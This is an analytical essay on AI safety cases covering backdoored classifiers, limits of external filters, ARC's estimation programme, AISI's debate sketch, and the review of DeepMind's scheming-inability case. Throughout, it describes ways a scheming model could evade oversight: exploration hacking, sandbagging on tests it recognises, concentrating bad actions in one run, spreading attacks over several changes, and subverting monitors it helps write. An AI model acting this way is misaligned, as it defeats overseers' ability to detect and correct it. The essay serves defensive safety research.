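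The main result is that, if unforgeable digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. Whoever holds a secret key can then make the classifier give any answer they want by slightly altering the input. Without the key, nobody with black-box access and a feasible amount of computing can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The backdoored checker would therefore pass the company's 3.6 million tests exactly as the honest one would, and an accomplice of the vendor could still get any harmful change through.

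For certain simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. This proof relies on a different assumption, that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve.

The theorem shows that a malicious trainer could build such a checker. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training ever produces one by accident, and most vendors have no motive to build one. The company can also address the premise of a malicious trainer by training its own checker or getting good evidence of how the vendor trained it. The theorem does rule out a worst-case guarantee based on black-box tests alone, because a checker with a backdoor would produce the same results as one without.

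### Filters outside the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different limit, on filters that stand outside a model and try to block harmful prompts or outputs. The theorem about prompts has three assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that someone can lock quickly but that nobody can open without doing a set amount of computation.
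- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- There are many different innocent prompts, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any such source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones.

Their theorem about outputs is closer to the company's situation, since its checker reads what the agent produces. The theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Under that assumption, for every model there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

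In both theorems, "some" refers to a model constructed for the proof. For outputs, the definition of harm is also chosen for the proof. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until somebody exploited them. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that cost more than \$60 million in 2016. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't show that any model in use has the weakness.

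They conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters that have no access to a model's internals. But they prove only that no method of building external filters works for every possible model, and the company needs a filter for just one agent. The company may also be able to avoid the proof's assumptions, for example by using more computation for a prompt filter than for the agent, or by accepting only a narrow set of standard requests so that the filter doesn't have to let through a great variety of innocent prompts.

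Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose using a separate AI without goals of its own as a guardrail for a more dangerous one. They accept that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the dangerous system at all. A company might answer that its trusted model is good at judging code but poor at writing it. That answer is plausible today, but it becomes less persuasive if the same capabilities underlie both jobs.

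### Estimating failure from a model's structure

If tests from outside can't establish a very low failure rate, an alternative is to examine the component's internals. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless until its release. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues report that developers have begun to deploy probes, which are simple programs that read a model's internal activations. They consider the more advanced methods too immature for broad safety-critical use.

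The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, has a more ambitious aim. It wants to calculate how often a model will fail catastrophically from the model's structure, without waiting to see a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, describes the hoped-for steps:

1. Watch the model during training and record structure as it forms.
2. Use that structure to improve an estimator, a program that predicts the model's behaviour from its weights.
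3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

Studying the checker's weights could establish a miss rate too low to establish by testing. Suppose the checker passes a harmful change only when two internal conditions occur together. Each occurs once in 10,000 harmful changes, independently of the other, so the miss rate is one in 100 million. In 100,000 tests, each condition would occur about ten times, but the two would almost certainly never occur together, and the company could claim only that the miss rate is below 0.00003. It would need 300 million tests to support the true figure. Someone who could work out from the weights what both conditions are, and that they are independent, could support it without testing.

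Independence is the difficult part, as it was for pairs of checkers. ARC wants to break a model into pieces that are each too simple to be dangerous and that can't combine to produce a bad result. ARC tries never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

ARC's researcher illustrates that rule with the question of how many whole numbers up to $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. If 520 numbers in a random sample of 1,000 do, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC's kind of estimator presumes that even and odd are equally common and that one number's result is no evidence about another's. The 20 even results beyond the expected 500 then change the count only within the sample, so the estimate for all billion or so numbers stays at practically 50%. If the presumption were wrong, the estimator could do very badly. ARC hopes that every such failure has a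 structural reason, which somebody could find and add to the estimator.

The best argument for this programme is that it addresses all the earlier problems together. A calculation from the weights isn't limited by $3/n$, doesn't give the model a test it could recognise, and might reveal a failure that no tester would trigger.

So far, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of simple neural networks, averaged over random settings of their weights. Training gives real models a lot of structure, and the researcher says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using it. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs or on defining what counts as a catastrophe. It accepts that a finished program can in principle be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals only its behaviour, which is why it plans to watch the training. A company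 that buys a finished checker couldn't apply the method unless the vendor had watched the checker's training.

ARC is willing to estimate the mix of inputs from samples because nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimised to fool anyone. But when a checker oversees an agent, the checker's inputs come from the agent, which can change what it submits. The estimate would then have to cover the agent and the checker together.

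### Simple components and limits on use

Supporters of the opposing programme want to make such estimates unnecessary. They would keep the most important components simple, test everything else from outside, and restrict what the system may do until the evidence is good enough. Much of this comes from ordinary safety engineering. Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs and designs that differ little from proven ones, and in 2011 they urged engineers to prefer designs for which evidence is easy to collect. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether watching and blocking an AI's actions will be enough to prevent harm.

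Its best argument is that limiting use lowers the reliability the company has to demonstrate. A miss rate of 0.0003 is inadequate for an agent that might submit 10,000 harmful changes, since about three would get through. If the company allows only 100 changes to sensitive code before people review the whole arrangement, the chance that any harmful one gets through is at most 3%, even if all 100 are harmful. The company can also add a simple access limit for the most sensitive files, and none of these steps requires anyone to understand a neural network.

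The limits also help when the tests are misleading. Suppose $\delta$ turns out to be 0.02. The risk is then up to about 87% over the same 100 changes, but only up to about 10% over five. A company that doesn't trust its tests can compensate by allowing fewer changes or by making each one easier to undo.

An agent that may make five sensitive changes between reviews saves the company much less work than one that may make thousands, and competitors may accept looser limits. Learned checkers are also still needed to catch any harm that simple rules don't cover. If the agent can find a harmful change that the checker always misses, it needs only one permitted attempt to cause that harm.

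For a company deciding in late 2026, limits on use are still the better investment, because ARC can't yet produce a failure estimate for any real checker. The case for ARC's research gets stronger as models get better at recognising tests, because each increase in $\delta$ forces the company to tighten its limits, and at some point the agent won't be worth using without evidence from inside.

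## Two AI safety cases that rest on component guarantees

When engineers build a system from existing parts, the contract for each part supplies one piece of the system's safety case. Graydon and Bate, in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, give the example of a heavy lorry's fuel gauge. The main argument covers the hazards, such as the driver losing control when the lorry runs out of fuel and the engine stops. It relies on claims about the gauge's components, and a separate argument for each component shows that the component meets its guarantee when its assumptions hold. The engineers must then show that the rest of the lorry satisfies those assumptions.

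One component converts a sensor reading $f$ into a percentage:

$$\max\left(0,\ \min\left(100,\ \left\lfloor 100\cdot\frac{f-f_{\min}}{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}\right\rfloor\right)\right)$$

Here $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the readings for an empty tank and a full one. If a faulty sensor reads far too high, the formula gives 100. The component still meets its contract, but the driver sees a full tank. Only someone who considers the whole lorry can tell that this is dangerous, so Graydon and Bate want engineers to repeat the safety analysis for every system that uses a component, even if all the component's stated assumptions hold. They argue that no list of assumptions can be presumed complete, because developers can't reliably name everything their software depends on. Unrecorded assumptions have caused accidents, including the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

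A list of assumptions can still be complete relative to a fault tree, a diagram of the ways in which components could cause a particular failure. Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues propose checking the list this way in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*. Their example is an aircraft's brakes, which must respond within 10 milliseconds. The contract allows 4 milliseconds for the control unit, 4 for the hydraulics, 0.1 for the link between them and 1 for the emergency mode, a total of 9.1. These figures also depend on the processor and the compiler, which fault trees can easily omit. A contract that covers everything in the tree can therefore still miss them, so the engineers added them separately.

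In an AI safety case, the equivalent of the fault tree is a list of ways the AI could cause harm. In two published cases, researchers try to build such an argument on components that nobody can fully inspect.

### The debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and colleagues at AISI, concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does research inside an AI company. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in questions, let the agent run for perhaps 12 hours on work that would take a person a week or two, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the model advises the developers but can't run code, and it would need its own safety argument.

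The developers train the agent through debate, using the judge's verdict as the reward. The argument that the agent is safe has four premises.

| Premise | Component relied on | What the component must achieve | Evidence proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | The training process | Neither debater could do much better with a different policy | A proof that efficient debaters exist, signs that training has levelled off, and a guarantee about exploration |
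| At equilibrium, at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of answers are wrong | The debate rules and the judge | Correct answers win | A proof about the rules, trial debates and tests of the judge |
| In use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$ | Continued training | Corrections arrive before the agent's behaviour drifts far | Evidence that the developers have set up the training correctly |
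| The setting can tolerate an error rate of $\varepsilon$ | The isolated datacentre and its resets | A disaster takes more bad actions than the agent can fit into one run | An analysis of possible attacks, and a calculation |

Most of this evidence did not exist when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch. They wanted to show what a developer would have to establish, and concluded that the argument was not strong with the techniques available then.

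### Debaters that hold back

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If training has levelled off, small changes to the debaters no longer help, but a very different strategy might still do better. The argument needs evidence that no strategy would do much better.

Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main threat. A debater that could make a strong counterargument might never do so, to keep people from learning about it. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that occurs, so it can't teach the debater to use that argument. The scores level off, which from outside looks just like an equilibrium.

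To rule this out, a developer would need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up much reward. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to get one, but one of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it had already found a strong strategy. The evidence is weak because the test relies on the opponent to search properly, and if both debaters are copies of one model, they may have the same reason to hold back.

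Even so, an exploration guarantee is a better target than a direct proof that the model isn't scheming, because scheming is hard to define, whereas the reward a debater has passed up is a number. But the guarantee is useful only if the reward is right.

The sketch lists other ways training could fall short. It could get stuck at a mediocre strategy. The debaters might need impractically long arguments to express something a model knows only from seeing many examples. Or a model might use its knowledge of the training process to steer its own training, which Buhl and colleagues rule out by assuming that the agent isn't extremely superhuman. They admit that their choice of exploration hacking as the main threat is "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

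### Arguments that nobody can refute

Developers need debate because they can't check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an ideal process, $M$, in which a judge would assess every possible argument and counterargument. If every claim splits into ten smaller ones, for six levels, $M$ needs a million judgments, while a debate needs only one because it follows a single path. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as $M$, and that those answers are mostly true.

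Obfuscated arguments can make debate and $M$ disagree. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater can find the wrong step with a feasible amount of computation. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't say where the argument fails, so it can't win under older debate rules. $M$ would reject the argument because it examines every step.

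The sketch relied on a then-unpublished protocol, which its inventors, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, published in June 2025 in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A prover divides its argument into steps, and an estimator gives each step a probability. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw, because it can rate each of the 100 steps as 99% likely, which makes the whole argument only 37% likely if the steps are independent. The prover then has to show which ratings are wrong, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where its own flaw is. The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent.

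This result provides much of the proof that the sketch needed, but it holds only for stable arguments, in which slightly different probabilities don't change the conclusion. The 100-step argument isn't stable, because if the estimator rates each step at 99.9% instead of 99%, the whole argument becomes 90% likely. The protocol gives no answer to unstable questions, so Buhl and colleagues treat instability mainly as a threat to usefulness. They offer no evidence that typical research questions are stable. If most aren't, developers might go back to an agent that answers everything, and the safety case would no longer apply.

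The sketch also defines honesty as giving correct answers, so a debater that hides signals in accurate reports, as in Holland and colleagues' proof, counts as honest.

### The judge

Whether $M$ gives true answers depends heavily on the judge. In the sketch, the judge is a model that imitates human judgment, because people couldn't decide so many debates themselves. The judge's random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones won't, since the debaters can learn to exploit them. So a low average error on ordinary questions isn't enough for the judge, just as it isn't for a reward model.

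The people might be biased, and the model might misrepresent them. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human bias in trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, though the results may not carry over to other questions. The judge model could also misrepresent people deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the agent. The proposed evidence is a set of tests showing that the judge isn't capable of such deception. But the debates need a capable judge, and such tests might not reassure anyone about one.

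Some false arguments could get past a judge who makes no mistakes. A debater could use the word "safe" to mean "passed its tests" in one step and "unable to cause harm" in another. Each step might be true by its own definition, so a judge who sees only one of them would find no error. Rules that let debaters cross-examine each other about earlier statements can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include them. Conversely, some true answers are hard to defend step by step, perhaps including an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running. An agent trained by debate might learn to avoid them.

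### Low-stakes settings

A debater that has reached equilibrium may still behave differently on new kinds of work, or it may have been pretending all along. Buhl and colleagues therefore keep training the agent while it is in use. Debaters argue about every answer and action, and the developers update the agent after every $k$ decisions.

This gives mistakes time to do damage before a correction arrives, so it is acceptable only in what Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions can do only a little harm. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision can cost, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss then grows no faster than

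$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

The part with $\sqrt{T}$ covers mistakes that training can correct. Per decision, this part shrinks as $T$ grows, because the agent keeps learning. The part with $\varepsilon'$ covers mistakes that win debates, which further training on the same debates will not remove. If $k$ is 10, $\varepsilon'$ is 1%, and the two parts have the same constant factor, the uncorrectable mistakes become the larger part after a million decisions. After that, more frequent updates help very little.

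A bound on total loss is useful when losses add up. But sabotage may work only after a certain number of bad actions, $Z$. Buhl and colleagues propose calculating whether an agent that takes $n$ actions in a run could reach $Z$, but they give no figures.

Suppose $n$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so the agent takes ten bad actions per run on average. The chance that a run ends in disaster depends on what the 1% means.

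| Bad actions needed ($Z$) | Each action is bad with probability 1%, independently | 1% on average, bunched as badly as possible | At most 1% in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.99% | 100% | Up to 100% |
| 20 | 0.33% | 50% | 0 |
| 30 | 1 in 5 million | 33% | 0 |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 10% | 0 |

The figures for independent errors look reassuring, but the safety case can't use them. Buhl and colleagues assume, cautiously, that a scheming agent uses each of its errors to do as much harm as possible. Such an agent could behave perfectly in two runs out of three and take 30 bad actions in the third, and its average error rate would still be 1%. An average guarantees only that

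$$\Pr[\text{at least } Z \text{ bad actions in a run}]\ \le\ \frac{n\varepsilon}{Z}.$$

The developer therefore needs either a limit that holds in every run or a $Z$ far larger than $n\varepsilon$. Updates during a run make a burst of bad actions harder, but only if the debates expose those actions.

A company whose agent writes product code falls in the table's top row, because one back door is enough to cause a disaster. Before using this safety case, the company would have to redesign its product so that no single change could do serious damage.

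### What could reduce $Z$

The value of $Z$ comes from an analysis of possible attacks, and Buhl and colleagues give several reasons it might be wrong. Continued training could make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions. The agent could also write a paper full of true but misleading statements, and a debate about whether each statement is true would not catch this.

The calculation also treats each run separately. An agent that can interfere with the reset could carry its work from one run to the next. Even without that link, copies of the same model might independently arrive at the same plan and each do part of it. If $Z$ is 100 and each run contributes ten bad actions, the copies would need ten runs.

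The sketch adds a check on each finished paper. Developers train a version of the model to debate whether the paper contains false claims, repeat the debate several times, and use the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition catches chance errors, but all the debates share a judge, so a flaw the judge doesn't understand will get through all of them.

The three listed dangers are false papers, malicious code hidden in the results, and the agent's escape from the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues work out the argument only for false papers. A real case would have to cover all three and show that the list is complete.

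### DeepMind's case that its model couldn't scheme

Google DeepMind's researchers took a different route in 2025. Rather than argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was honest, they argued that it was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming even if it was misaligned. To cause such harm inside the company, they reasoned, a model would need both of these abilities:

- stealth equal to that of the most skilled people, so that it could act without anyone noticing
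- at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them

They then used tests to argue that the model lacked at least one of the two.

DeepMind set the standard for stealth by comparing AI with employees. According to DeepMind, ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If oversight works at least as well on AI, a model would have to be as stealthy as those few people to succeed. The safety case therefore relied on both the model's limitations and the company's oversight, a trusted component that DeepMind had barely described.

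*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and for listing many of its defeaters. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one.

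The reviewers found the test results weakly convincing. They considered two of the five stealth tests informative, one about covering tracks and one about evading a monitor. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked much the same thing, whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. Failure on these tests was moderate evidence that the model couldn't pass them reliably, but weak evidence that it couldn't scheme in real use. The model might also have recognised the tests and failed on purpose, a possibility DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out.

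### Five objections to the oversight assumption

Better tests would not have rescued the argument if the oversight assumption was wrong. The reviewers made five objections to it:

1. DeepMind didn't specify the oversight. Nobody outside could tell who reviewed the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. "Internal deployment" might have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with around 185,000 employees.
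2. DeepMind asserted that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm by employees. Its diagram cited "threat modelling and examples", but the paper contained only a short paragraph of reasoning.
3. AI differs from employees in ways that matter for oversight. It can act faster and produce more than people can review, thousands of copies can share one flaw, and it may write code that its reviewers don't understand.
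4. Oversight of AI will probably be weaker in practice. Companies save money by reviewing less, and people relax as a system builds up a good record.
5. Human overseers fail in predictable ways. They trust automated systems too much, get tired of alerts and work under time pressure. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

The reviewers supported the objection about employees with three cases of unequal strength. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than \$460 million in 45 minutes, which falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm (losses above \$1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties). At the French bank Société Générale, a trader hid his positions, which fits DeepMind's picture of a skilled insider fairly well. A much better example is the faulty update that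 the security company CrowdStrike released in 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated \$2 billion or more in losses.

Nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to hide anything, which makes the problem worse for DeepMind's argument. If an honest mistake can pass ordinary checks and do that much damage, a saboteur could do the same with a change that looks like one, without exceptional stealth. Google also sends software updates to billions of devices.

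DeepMind had already listed several of the other objections as defeaters, including AI's speed, its possible superhuman coding skill and the economic pressure to review less. DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the near future, but did not estimate how likely these defeaters were or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The reviewers added that if AI helps write the monitors and logging systems, it can attack oversight itself.

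The reviewers showed that the published argument didn't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme successfully. This doesn't show that the model was dangerous. It may well have lacked that ability, and the reviewers did not claim otherwise.

### A claim that a test could refute

In August 2026 two of the reviewers, Barrett and Bloomfield, returned to the problem with other colleagues but without DeepMind. They asked whether RobotCorp, the fictional company that wants a coding agent for its robots, could use DeepMind's argument as the safety case for a component it buys.

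RobotCorp couldn't rely on DeepMind's safety case. Viewed as a contract, the case assumed DeepMind's oversight, which a customer doesn't get when buying the model. Its guarantee was also too weak, because the harm threshold was too high for RobotCorp, which considers a single death or a loss of \$10 million unacceptable.

RobotCorp's draft safety case had inherited the assumption that oversight works at least as well on AI as on employees. Barrett and colleagues withdrew it. They did not claim to have disproved it. Their complaint was that it contained no quantity and that no measurement could count against it, so it gave the case no protection. They replaced it with a claim of this form:

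$$\Pr[\text{a harmful change is stopped before merging}\mid\text{the stated adversary made it}]\ \ge\ E,$$

with a rate of false alarms that the developers can live with. The limit on false alarms rules out a system that simply blocks every change.

The stated adversary writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. It can read all the code, its history and the full review process, and it can spread an attack over any number of changes within three months. But it can't alter the systems that check the code or the records that link each change to an approved request.

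Five controls are supposed to achieve the detection rate:

- A gate blocks any change that doesn't correspond to an approved request.
- Several different tools check every change, on machines that the agent can't alter.
- Another tool analyses the agent's changes together, looking for behaviour that no single change contains.
- Two people review each safety-relevant change. The person who gave the agent its task isn't one of them, and they don't see the agent's explanation during their first review.
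- If RobotCorp confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and removes all the agent's recent work from its software until someone has checked it again.

The claim applies only to a particular model version with a specific set of tools and permissions. After any update, the agent may propose changes but may not merge them until RobotCorp has repeated the tests.

### What the new claim gains

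RobotCorp can now test its claim by having people plant harmful changes and counting how many get through. If too many do, it can reject the claim. Nobody could have tested a general comparison between AI and employees this way. The claim also separates what the company can enforce, such as the agent's lack of access to the checking systems, from what it has to measure.

Barrett and colleagues list ten defeaters of the old oversight argument and treat four as cancelled: the agent may write better code than any reviewer, it produces more than people can read, it can split an attack over several changes, and its descriptions can influence reviewers. The new claim no longer depends on a reviewer being able to outwit the agent, so these facts don't contradict it. But "cancelled" is a little too strong, because each of them could still make the detection rate low. The improvement is that a good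 test would reveal their effect.

Three more defeaters concern timing, and answering them partly requires new commitments. Checks before merging reduce the danger that RobotCorp responds too late, and the rule about updates deals with an agent that becomes more capable. Suspending the agent doesn't remove harmful code from robots that customers already own, so RobotCorp would also have to audit the code, perhaps recall the robots, and rely on physical limits that software can't override. Barrett and colleagues record the risk that remains.

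### What remains unproved

Neither $E$ nor the acceptable rate of false alarms has a value yet. The safety case marks every piece of evidence for the five controls "to be gathered". Graydon and Bate recommend that each contract state whether its guarantee is a design target or a confirmed fact, and by that standard $E$ is a design target. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this, and they changed the decision the case supports from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund development of the controls.

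RobotCorp's overall target gives some idea of how high $E$ would have to be. The company wants the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000, and the case allots a quarter of that, 1 in 40,000, to scheming. Suppose the robots' physical limits fail to prevent harm from at most 1% of the harmful changes that get through, whichever changes the agent chooses. If the agent makes $m$ attempts, then

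$$m\,(1-E)\times 0.01\ \le\ \frac{1}{40{,}000}.$$

For a single attempt, $E$ must be at least 99.75%. For ten attempts it must be at least 99.975%, and to support that figure with 95% confidence, RobotCorp would have to plant about 12,000 harmful changes and catch them all. Even this is too lenient, because it assigns the whole scheming allowance to product code, leaving none for direct attacks on the company's finances or other systems. Barrett and colleagues haven't yet divided the allowance between the two, and they note that nobody has derived the overall target of 1 in 10,000.

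The planned tests are also narrower than the claim. The adversary may spread an attack over any number of changes, but the tests of the tool that looks at changes together only use attacks spread over two to five changes. There is no established practice for such a tool, so nobody knows what detection rate to expect. The people who write the test attacks may be less capable than the adversary, and if RobotCorp asks an AI to write them instead, it has to trust that AI to try its hardest.

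The case also assumes that the controls don't share a weakness. The checking tools might all miss the same kind of flaw, especially if the agent helped write them, so RobotCorp would count only tools that the agent had no part in and measure whether those tools miss the same things. As with N-version programming, independently developed tools could still miss the same attacks, and the tests would omit those attacks too if nobody had thought of them.
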